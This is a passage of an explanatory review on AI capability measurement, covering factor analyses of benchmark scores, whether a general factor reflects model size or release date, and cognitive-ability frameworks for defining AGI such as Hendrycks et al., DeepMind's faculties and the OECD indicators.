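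The component may reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming and multi-step work. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five models with the most similar results. If a Claude model's gaps were filled using other Claude models, the family would have looked more distinctive than it is.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken the effect of model size for a capability. Developers measure size in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Size in this sense has no equivalent in human test-takers, and larger models generally do better on most tests.

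Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, although individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so model size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but not most of it.

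Kearns went further and argued that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. No single factor dominated in Kearns's own model, which adds size and an S-shaped relationship between capability and score. However, a version with only one of these two changes gives a different result.

| Relationship between capability and score | Includes size? | Shares of the largest factors |
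|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The curve broke up the dominant factor, while adding size barely changed the factors' shares. Size is worth including because it improved the statistics that balance fit against complexity, but these results don't show that the general factor had been measuring size. The curve doesn't always have the same effect. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

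Kearns's model was also meant to predict scores on new tasks better. Kearns hid each task in turn, learned the relationship from the AI models with the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. Kearns's model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

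### Six maps of the same leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard more thoroughly in *AI Cartography*, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled the questions, fitted six possible structures to each sample, and tested how well each structure predicted answers that had not been used to fit it.

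In the table, "misfit" is a standard measure of how far a structure is from the observed correlations, so lower is better. "Prediction" is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability of success to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so higher is better.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
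| A general ability that acts through an ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with the benchmark abilities correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure fit the data best but predicted new answers badly, which suggests that it had fit noise in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which did well on both fit and prediction. The structure with no general ability predicted new answers as well as the bifactor structure did, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are usually enough to predict the next one. The case for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which six unrelated abilities can't explain.

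The evidence for abilities specific to each benchmark is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures also left some questions more closely related than the structures predicted, including questions from different benchmarks. The benchmark a question comes from is evidently a poor guide to what the question measures besides general capability.

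Model size was closely tied to general ability. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in general ability and 0.52 units in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, the academic knowledge test. The abilities specific to the other five benchmarks changed by no more than 0.13 units in either direction. Larger models on this leaderboard do better at reasoning tests mostly because their general ability is higher.

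Training methods had a less uniform effect. Models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of "soft reasoning". If a single ability controlled every score, better training should raise them all together. However, the MuSR estimate was much less stable than the IFEval one, and teams that tune for instructions may differ from other teams in many ways. Training the same model with and without the tuning would show whether the tuning caused these differences.

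The researchers also ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for who submitted each model and how they had tuned it. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% were also in the top 10% of this ranking, but only one model was in the top 1% of both. A general factor can therefore be stable across thousands of models but help little in choosing between the best few.

### New kinds of test, new dimensions

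Most of these studies used text questions about knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that one factor explained much of the variation in scores. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, used a wider mix of questions. It applied multidimensional item response theory, which estimates several abilities for each test-taker instead of one, to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning, the same six that Hardy and colleagues had studied. The other ten tested safety, for example whether a model helps with harmful requests.

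Without using the benchmarks' labels, the method found two main dimensions that matched them fairly well, general reasoning and safety. All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the general reasoning dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. Some of the safety benchmarks also measured reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by confusing the two people.

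Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Without the ten safety benchmarks, the data could not have shown a safety dimension. It is also debatable whether safety counts as a second capability, since a model that refuses to write a phishing email may still be able to write one.

Including people in the comparison makes the limits of a single scale more obvious. An extension of the ECI adds human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both patterns, because it has to rank either the puzzles or the science questions as harder for everyone.

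The extension therefore has four scales, which its creators call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and legacy question answering. It predicted hidden scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of scales until its creators assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a family of models tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. There is strong evidence that describing people and models takes more than one scale, but more data could easily change the number from four.

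A third approach is to give models tests unlike the ones their developers usually aim for. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, first confirmed that ten common benchmarks produced a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests: completing a grid of patterns (Raven's matrices), searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

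The models' average on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which is evidence for a broad general ability. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Among the six models with results on both, they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. Both sets of puzzles seem to measure a separate visual ability that the standard benchmarks miss.

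The samples are too small to support much confidence. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. It is clearer that people and models had trouble with different formats. People got about 81% of the image puzzles right but only 43–44% of the text versions, whereas the models generally did better with text. Haznitrama and colleagues treat the two versions as measures of the same ability. That may be true for people, but the models' scores depended heavily on the format.

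### One factor fits, but several predict better

Zhu's study is the clearest example of how two reasonable methods can give opposite answers. Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which resemble paid work, measure anything beyond general capability. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data, and reported both failures and successes.

Zhu removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's release date, then checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

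When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on that factor at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loaded at 0.69. Even this version gives little support for a distinct ability to do paid work.

The other test concerned prediction, and worked as follows:

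1. Hide all the scores on one benchmark.
2. Summarize each model's other eleven scores in two ways, as a single average and as three factor scores.
3. Use four-fifths of the models to learn how each summary relates to the hidden benchmark.
4. Predict the hidden scores of the remaining fifth, and repeat until every model has had a turn.

Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the models being predicted, so those models' scores couldn't influence the result. The single average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and the three factor scores explained 80.8%, leaving about a sixth less variation unexplained. The improvement was statistically clear and appeared whether Zhu used two, three, four or five factors.

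That result came from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhu also tried three other learning methods, and the result depended on the type of method.

| Learning method | Type | Reduction in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Linear | 0.037 |
| Elastic net | Linear | 0.036 |
| Random forest | Tree-based | −0.23 |
| Gradient boosting | Tree-based | −0.18 |

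Using three factors made the tree-based methods' predictions much worse. These methods divide the models into groups by thresholds, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5, and then predict from the scores in each group. General capability is probably spread across all three factor scores, since the first one alone explained only 11% of the variation. A linear method can recover the general level by adding the three scores together, but a tree has to approximate the sum with many small divisions, and 96 configurations are too few examples for that.

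The reversal therefore reflects the learning methods more than the benchmarks. The linear methods were also more accurate with the single average, so their results deserve more weight. Still, the extra information is evidently easy to lose, and someone who tried only a random forest would have concluded that the single average was best.

The structural and predictive results are compatible because the tests behind them have different standards. Parallel analysis keeps another factor only if it accounts for much of the variation across the whole suite, while the predictive test requires only a small, reliable reduction in error. Body measurements are similar. Tall people tend to have longer arms and legs, so one "body size" factor would explain most of the variation in measurements, but a tailor who also knows someone's leg length will still make better trousers.

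Zhu suggests that the small sample also contributed, because it was large enough for the predictive test but not for the structural one. But a larger sample would not have been enough unless the pattern of scores had changed too. The threshold in parallel analysis falls towards 1 as the number of models grows, and the second eigenvalue was only 0.91.

The predictive result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks are special. The three-factor summary helped slightly more with the other eight benchmarks, where it reduced error by 0.048 on average. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven used to predict it. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether they add something new. The result does support publishing the separate scores, since the average loses information about nearly every benchmark in the suite.

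### Does one factor mean one capability?

Benchmarks can correlate for several reasons, so even if every method had produced a single factor, that would not prove that models have a single general capability.

Release date is the simplest possible explanation for the correlations between scores. Suppose developers improve several unrelated skills every year, so that a model's score on each skill is the sum of a shared time trend and an independent part specific to that skill. If the trend has three times the variance of the independent part, the correlation between any two skills is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, about the level that Epoch AI found. Factor analysis would then show a strong general factor, even though scores on different skills would be uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

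In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error for this change is very wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and Zhu removed only a straight-line trend, so some effect of time may remain. This evidence suggests that release date explains much of the general factor but not all of it. For a buyer comparing current models, correlations among models of about the same age are the most relevant.

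Size could work in the same way, by raising many separate skills at once. But larger and newer models are more capable on average, so adjusting for size or date also removes real progress. These adjustments can show what the benchmarks have in common beyond size or date, but not whether larger models improve because one underlying ability grows or because many separate skills do.

Developers' choices provide another explanation. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. There are past examples of each. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict text and became good at many tasks that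 had previously needed specialized systems.

The Claude dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, although that training may improve other skills too. The best test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what is in its training data. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which makes the published selection misleading. Haznitrama and colleagues' psychological tests are a reasonable attempt, but their mixed results don't settle the question.

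Finally, the tests may be too similar. Kearns's strongest correlation, 0.93, was between a task about penguins in a table and one about coloured objects, both of which involve looking up attributes in a list. All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice. Zhu's suite left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that safety benchmarks also duplicate one another and correlate heavily. Part of the general factor may be the ability to read English instructions and answer in the right format, if every test requires it.

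These explanations can all be partly true, and more correlations between benchmark scores won't show how much each one contributes. Training experiments could. For example, researchers could train a model only on programming and test whether it also improves at chemistry, law and visual reasoning, as it should if one general capability underlies them all.

### Useful without being real

The number of capabilities that benchmarks measure arguably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to summarize or predict scores. The median correlation between the ECI and the benchmarks it contains is 0.90, according to Epoch AI. That figure is somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index, but Zhu's average explained 77% of the variation in benchmarks it did not include. When Ai2 ranked models by how well they should do on a random set of hidden questions, the plain average was slightly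 better than the more sophisticated BenchMIRT. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Its predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's overall score on the benchmark.

This is a good defence of using one number, but the number then works only while the reasons for the correlations hold. If benchmarks correlate because every developer pursues the same goals, the number will fail for a company that concentrates on one field. It may also fail on new kinds of task, as the image puzzles suggest. Evidence of a general ability would justify more confidence in both cases, because that ability would persist if the training goals or the tests changed. Even among current benchmarks, the correlation with the ECI falls as low as 0.46, so anyone interested in a particular skill should also look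 at the benchmark score for that skill.

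## Can existing benchmarks fill in a framework of cognitive abilities?

Factor analysis infers abilities from scores. Some researchers instead start by listing the abilities that a general intelligence needs, usually drawing on research into human minds, and then look for a test of each. Their list doesn't depend on which benchmarks exist, so an untested ability shows up as a gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to another advantage, that if researchers settle the list in advance, a model can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks.

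Existing benchmarks cover some parts of these lists well, especially knowledge, language and maths, but cover others badly or not at all. Even a large collection of benchmarks may not show which ability a model lacks.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper's list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

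One standard version of the framework has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, combined general with specialist knowledge, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. This left ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
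|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
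| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had no points at all.

The framework divides each ability's points among narrower skills, often with a pass mark on a particular test. Arithmetic is worth 2 points, and a model earns both by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Science is also worth 2 points. A model earns both with top grades on US Advanced Placement exams in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology, and gets 1 point for a top grade in only one. Graders also have to check, for example by rephrasing the questions, that the model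 hasn't memorized the answers.

The framework uses tests only to check skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks rather than a dataset, and expect graders to use the best tests available at the time. Someone could replace GSM8K without changing what "arithmetic" means or how many points it is worth. This makes the framework more stable than an index whose meaning changes when its benchmarks do.

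But errors in a benchmark's questions can make its pass mark misleading. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of GSM8K's questions have errors, such as a wrong answer key. A model that solved every sound question and missed every faulty one would score 91.2%. To score above 95%, it would also have to give the expected answer to more than 40% of the faulty questions. None of the 11 models compared scored above 95% on the original questions, but GPT-4o scored 95.1% after the faulty ones were removed.

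Graders also have a lot of discretion. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, below the pass mark, but Hendrycks and colleagues give it full points for arithmetic, perhaps because they tested a later version or relied on other evidence. They accept that different graders will reach different totals, and say readers can judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

The project's web page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it is little help in assessing more recent claims of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that some abilities researchers consider part of general intelligence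 had not been tested directly on Astra.

A new rating could not show any progress in maths, because GPT-5 already has all 10 points. Astra would also get 10, even though it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. This limit is deliberate, since the framework measures how close a model is to an educated adult, not how far it exceeds one.

### Frameworks without a total

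Google DeepMind's framework compares models with a sample of real people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

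Problem solving and social cognition complete the list of ten, and each combines several of the basic faculties.

The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. Give the AI system a wide range of private tasks aimed at each faculty, in varied formats, and have an independent party check the tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
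3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some. Most people would not meet the first standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). The real share is higher because human abilities tend to go together.

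The framework has no ratings of real AI systems yet, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical ones. When Google DeepMind published it in March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public hackathon to build the evaluations the framework needs.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on expert judgement. Its nine AI Capability Indicators (2025) cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; the handling of objects; robotic intelligence; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts consciousness as a tenth indicator there.

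The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* explains that each indicator has five levels, from very basic functions at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5. A short description of each level states what AI systems at that level do accurately and consistently. An AI that sometimes writes a brilliant story but often fails would therefore not reach a high level on its best work alone. The indicators have no total score either.

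The three lists differ in what they count as an ability.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A tenth of the total | Measured separately | No indicator |
| Social skills | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | A faculty | An indicator |
| Physical movement | Left out | Part of generation | Two indicators |
| Creativity | Partly covered by fluency of ideas | No separate faculty | An indicator |
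| Metacognition | No separate ability | A faculty | Combined with critical thinking |

Some of these differences reflect different purposes. The OECD includes physical skills because it wants to compare AI with the full range of abilities that people use at work. But frameworks based on the same theory of the human mind can also give different results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives half the weight in its "generality" score to a single sensory and motor domain. A chatbot that scored zero on that domain and perfectly on everything else would get 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, so lacking a body would not lower the chatbot's score in their framework.

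### How ADeLe rates individual questions

All three frameworks have to decide which test belongs to which ability, but most tasks need several at once. A maths problem in a long document requires reading, memory and reasoning as well as maths. ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by rating every item on several abilities. It works as follows:

1. Experts write a rubric for each ability, with a description of what a low, medium or high demand looks like.
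2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate the items of existing benchmarks.
3. Evaluators test an AI model on the items and see how its success rate falls as the demand for an ability rises. The model's level is the point where it succeeds half the time.
4. To predict success on a new item, they rate its demands and compare them with the model's levels.

Suppose a model solves 95% of items at planning level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4. Its planning level is 3. On a benchmark with 90% level-1 items and 10% level-4 items, it should score 87%. On a benchmark split evenly between levels 3 and 4, it should score about 33%. The scores differ only because the second benchmark has harder items, but someone who saw only the scores might think the model was good at one kind of task and bad at another.

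*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they have cleared 85% of their attempts, because only the height helps predict what will happen when the bar is raised to three metres.

The prediction can only be as accurate as the difficulty ratings. Truong and colleagues describe research that predicted the difficulty of reading questions for schoolchildren from the questions' wording and content. The predictions correlated at 0.77 with the measured difficulty. Such predictions also work for multiple-choice factual questions, but Truong and colleagues say nobody has tested the method on complex tasks, such as open-ended writing or problems with many steps. A good forecast would be most valuable for those tasks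 because they are expensive to run and mark.

Using one language model to rate the questions that other language models will answer also looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric based on human experts' judgement, and that earlier research has found good agreement between AI and human raters. This is a reasonable defence of the method in general, but in their own study agreement varied widely between abilities.

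### Eighteen abilities become eight

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help employers decide which tasks to give AI. They used ADeLe's approach to profile six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work required.

The framework initially had 18 abilities, covering memory, control of thought and action, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rated more than 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks for each ability, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a level few people have).

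The two raters' scores had almost no correlation (0.09 or lower) for "attention and inhibitory control" and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. For the other 16, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. Some disagreements were systematic. For example, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini gave higher ratings for factual memory. Averaging the two ratings evens out these differences but doesn't show which rater was right.

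The next problem was that the demands were correlated. An item that required a lot of planning, for example, usually required a lot of several other abilities too. When a model fails such an item, it is hard to tell which ability it lacked. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged abilities with similar ratings, which left eight groups. They stress that two abilities in the same group may be quite different and merely tend to be needed for the same items.

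Merging abilities into a group gives them all the same level. The profile then can't show that a model is good at one and bad at another, even though finding such unexpected weaknesses is one of the main reasons to make a profile.

The researchers also had to decide how abilities combine. Sometimes one can make up for another, as when careful notes make up for a bad memory. In other cases the weakest ability decides the result. Their equation allows for both:

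z = α − (1/τ) ln[(1/K) Σ e^(−τ(c_k − D_k))]

- c_k is the model's level on ability k, and D_k is the item's demand for it.
- K is the number of abilities that the item needs, and the sum covers only those.
- τ sets how much the weakest ability matters. Near 0, the equation averages the gaps between level and demand. When τ is very large, only the worst gap counts.
- α is a constant that raises or lowers all the predictions.

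The logistic function then turns z into a probability of success. Suppose a model has level 2 in planning and level 5 in language, and an item demands level 3 in planning and level 2 in language. The model is one level short in planning and three levels above the demand in language. With α at 0, a simple average gives a 73% chance of success, and the weakest-ability rule gives 27%. With τ at 1, the value the researchers chose, the predicted chance is 42%.

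They chose that value by inventing 20 AI systems with known abilities, simulating their answers, and checking how well the method recovered the abilities. With τ at 1, the correlation between true and estimated levels was between 0.76 and 0.92 for every group. With a simple average, it fell as low as 0.61. But the simulated answers followed the same equation that the method uses to analyse them, so the test shows that the method works if the equation is right. Prunty and colleagues say they have yet to check whether real tasks behave this way.

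The table shows averages over the six real systems. The last column gives the strongest correlation between a group's estimate and any other group's. A value near 1 would mean that the two can hardly be distinguished using the data.

| Group | Items that need it | Success on those items | Estimated level | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 99% | 59% | 5.6 | 0.27 |
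| Social cognition | 42% | 65% | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| Language | 100% | 59% | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 59% | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 50% | 56% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57% | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 57% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 46% | 0.3 | 0.73 |

Success rates for six of the eight groups are between 56% and 59%, largely because the same items count towards most of them, but their estimated levels range from 1.2 to 5.6. These large differences come from subtle patterns in which items the systems failed, so they depend heavily on the demand ratings and the equation. The three groups with the lowest levels are also the hardest to separate from another group. Current systems are plausibly better at recalling facts than at reasoning about objects and actions, but the exact order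 of the lowest levels is less reliable.

### Too many tests of some abilities, too few of others

According to Burnell and colleagues, there are many useful tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Counting benchmarks overstates how well they cover an ability such as social cognition. Plenty of tests have that label, and about a third of Prunty and colleagues' items came from five benchmarks on emotions, social norms and theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes). But Burnell and colleagues say that many of the good existing benchmarks are completely public, so models may have trained on them. Prunty and colleagues have a similar worry about psychological tests. A model may pass a theory-of-mind test because it has seen many like it, without being able to work out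 what people believe in a new situation.

Some gaps exist because ordinary benchmarks start afresh with each item. Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks for memory storage include recalling yesterday's grocery list and summarizing the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. An ordinary benchmark can't test this kind of memory, however many items it has. Learning a skill through practice is hard to test for the same reason.

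Even abilities with many tests have few hard items. No item in Prunty and colleagues' set reached level 5 on any of the eight groups, and few reached level 4. Language was the most extreme case, since every item needed it but 97% were at levels 1 or 2. The OECD also says that its advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. Ratings near the top of these scales therefore rest mainly on judgement, which is a serious problem now that the strongest models are approaching or passing the human level in many areas.

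Both groups of framework designers see the gaps as a reason to build new tests. The OECD presents its indicators partly as a guide to which tests are needed. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are enough for a reliable evaluation and are working with academics on private replacements. They also want each task to isolate one faculty, which would reduce the entanglement that Prunty and colleagues found. However, Prunty and colleagues turned to existing benchmarks because carefully built tests can't keep up with the pace and scale companies need.

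### Do human categories fit machines?

People and machines can fail the same test for different reasons. In the working-memory test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen empty ones. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score once rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the image, although the text added no information.

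Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the test still measures part of working memory, because the models have to use the record to choose their next move. GPT-5's improvement suggests that its low score came mostly from difficulty reading images. Listing this score under "working memory" in a framework would be misleading about what needs fixing.

The frameworks differ on whether human kinds of memory apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human distinction between working memory and long-term storage. Many AI systems lack long-term storage and compensate by rereading a long history or searching through documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can create an illusion of general ability. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

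Burnell and colleagues think the distinction between short-term and long-term memory may be specific to the human brain. They would test a system with its built-in tools and measure only how well it keeps track of information, however it does so. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, and that a history test measures search rather than memory if the system can look up the answers. They would partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools.

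The choice of harness can change a result substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to AGI Society. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what a product can do, provided that the product has the same feature. The lower score is better evidence of what the model can do without that help. A framework needs to specify which of the two it is meant to measure before anyone runs the test.

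The list of human abilities may also leave out some that AI systems have. Burnell and colleagues mention that some systems can perceive their surroundings with laser scanners or generate images directly, which no human can do. They expect more such abilities to appear and call their list a starting point. Reading also differs, because people read with their eyes while language models receive text directly. Burnell and colleagues say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

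### What a total hides and what a profile hides

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the best argument against their total score. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would look almost complete, yet it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, likewise objects to weighting the scores equally, because points for speed can then make up for a complete inability to remember.

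The problem comes from adding up the points, which makes the total an arithmetic mean of the ten abilities, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. With a geometric mean, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero because neither has any points for memory storage, and the score would hide all the progress between them. Changing the weights has a smaller effect. If memory storage counted for a quarter of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 47.5% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable.

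A profile avoids choosing weights between abilities but not within them, because each of its scores is a small composite index with the same problems as a large one. GPT-5's 4 points for working memory consist of 2 out of 2 for text, 0 out of 2 for sound, 1 out of 4 for images and video, and 1 out of 2 for combining different kinds of input. A company that works only with text would see a mediocre score and miss that GPT-5 had full marks for the part the company needs.

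Profiles can also make models look more different than they are. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues tested all had similar strengths and weaknesses, and scores varied much more across abilities than across systems. The profile therefore mainly describes what current AI systems have in common, which helps in deciding whether to use AI for a task at all. For choosing between the systems, the average level gives much of the same information as the profile. It was 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, and between about 2.6 and 2.9 for the other four.

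The important exception was action planning and simulation, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had a level of 4.3 and the next best system had 2.4. A buyer who needed a model to plan would learn more from those two levels than from the averages, which put the two Gemini models close together. But planning was also among the hardest abilities to separate from the rest in the study, so the buyer would still need to try both models on a real planning task. Burnell and colleagues likewise say of their own framework that a cognitive profile can help explain why a system fails, but can't replace testing the system on the work it will do.

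## Do combined scores predict performance on real work?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. In their view, every benchmark reflects the choices of the particular people who made it, so a high score shows only how well a system does on the tasks they chose. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks.

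The logical part of this argument still holds, because the 59 benchmarks in the ECI are also a selection, and no score on them can prove anything about a task they leave out. But its examples are out of date. GLUE's nine tasks were all about English sentences, and developers usually trained a system further on each task before testing it, so success on one task was weak evidence of success on another. Current models take dozens of very different tests without separate training for each, and their scores on these tests are strongly correlated, so a finite set of tests can now predict a good deal about results on other tests. Whether it also predicts performance at work is an empirical question, which Keller and colleagues list among the open problems of AI measurement.

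A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a much larger electorate because pollsters know who the voters are, but nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks. For work, the US government's O*NET database provides a rough list. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares it with 29 benchmarks, which cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%.

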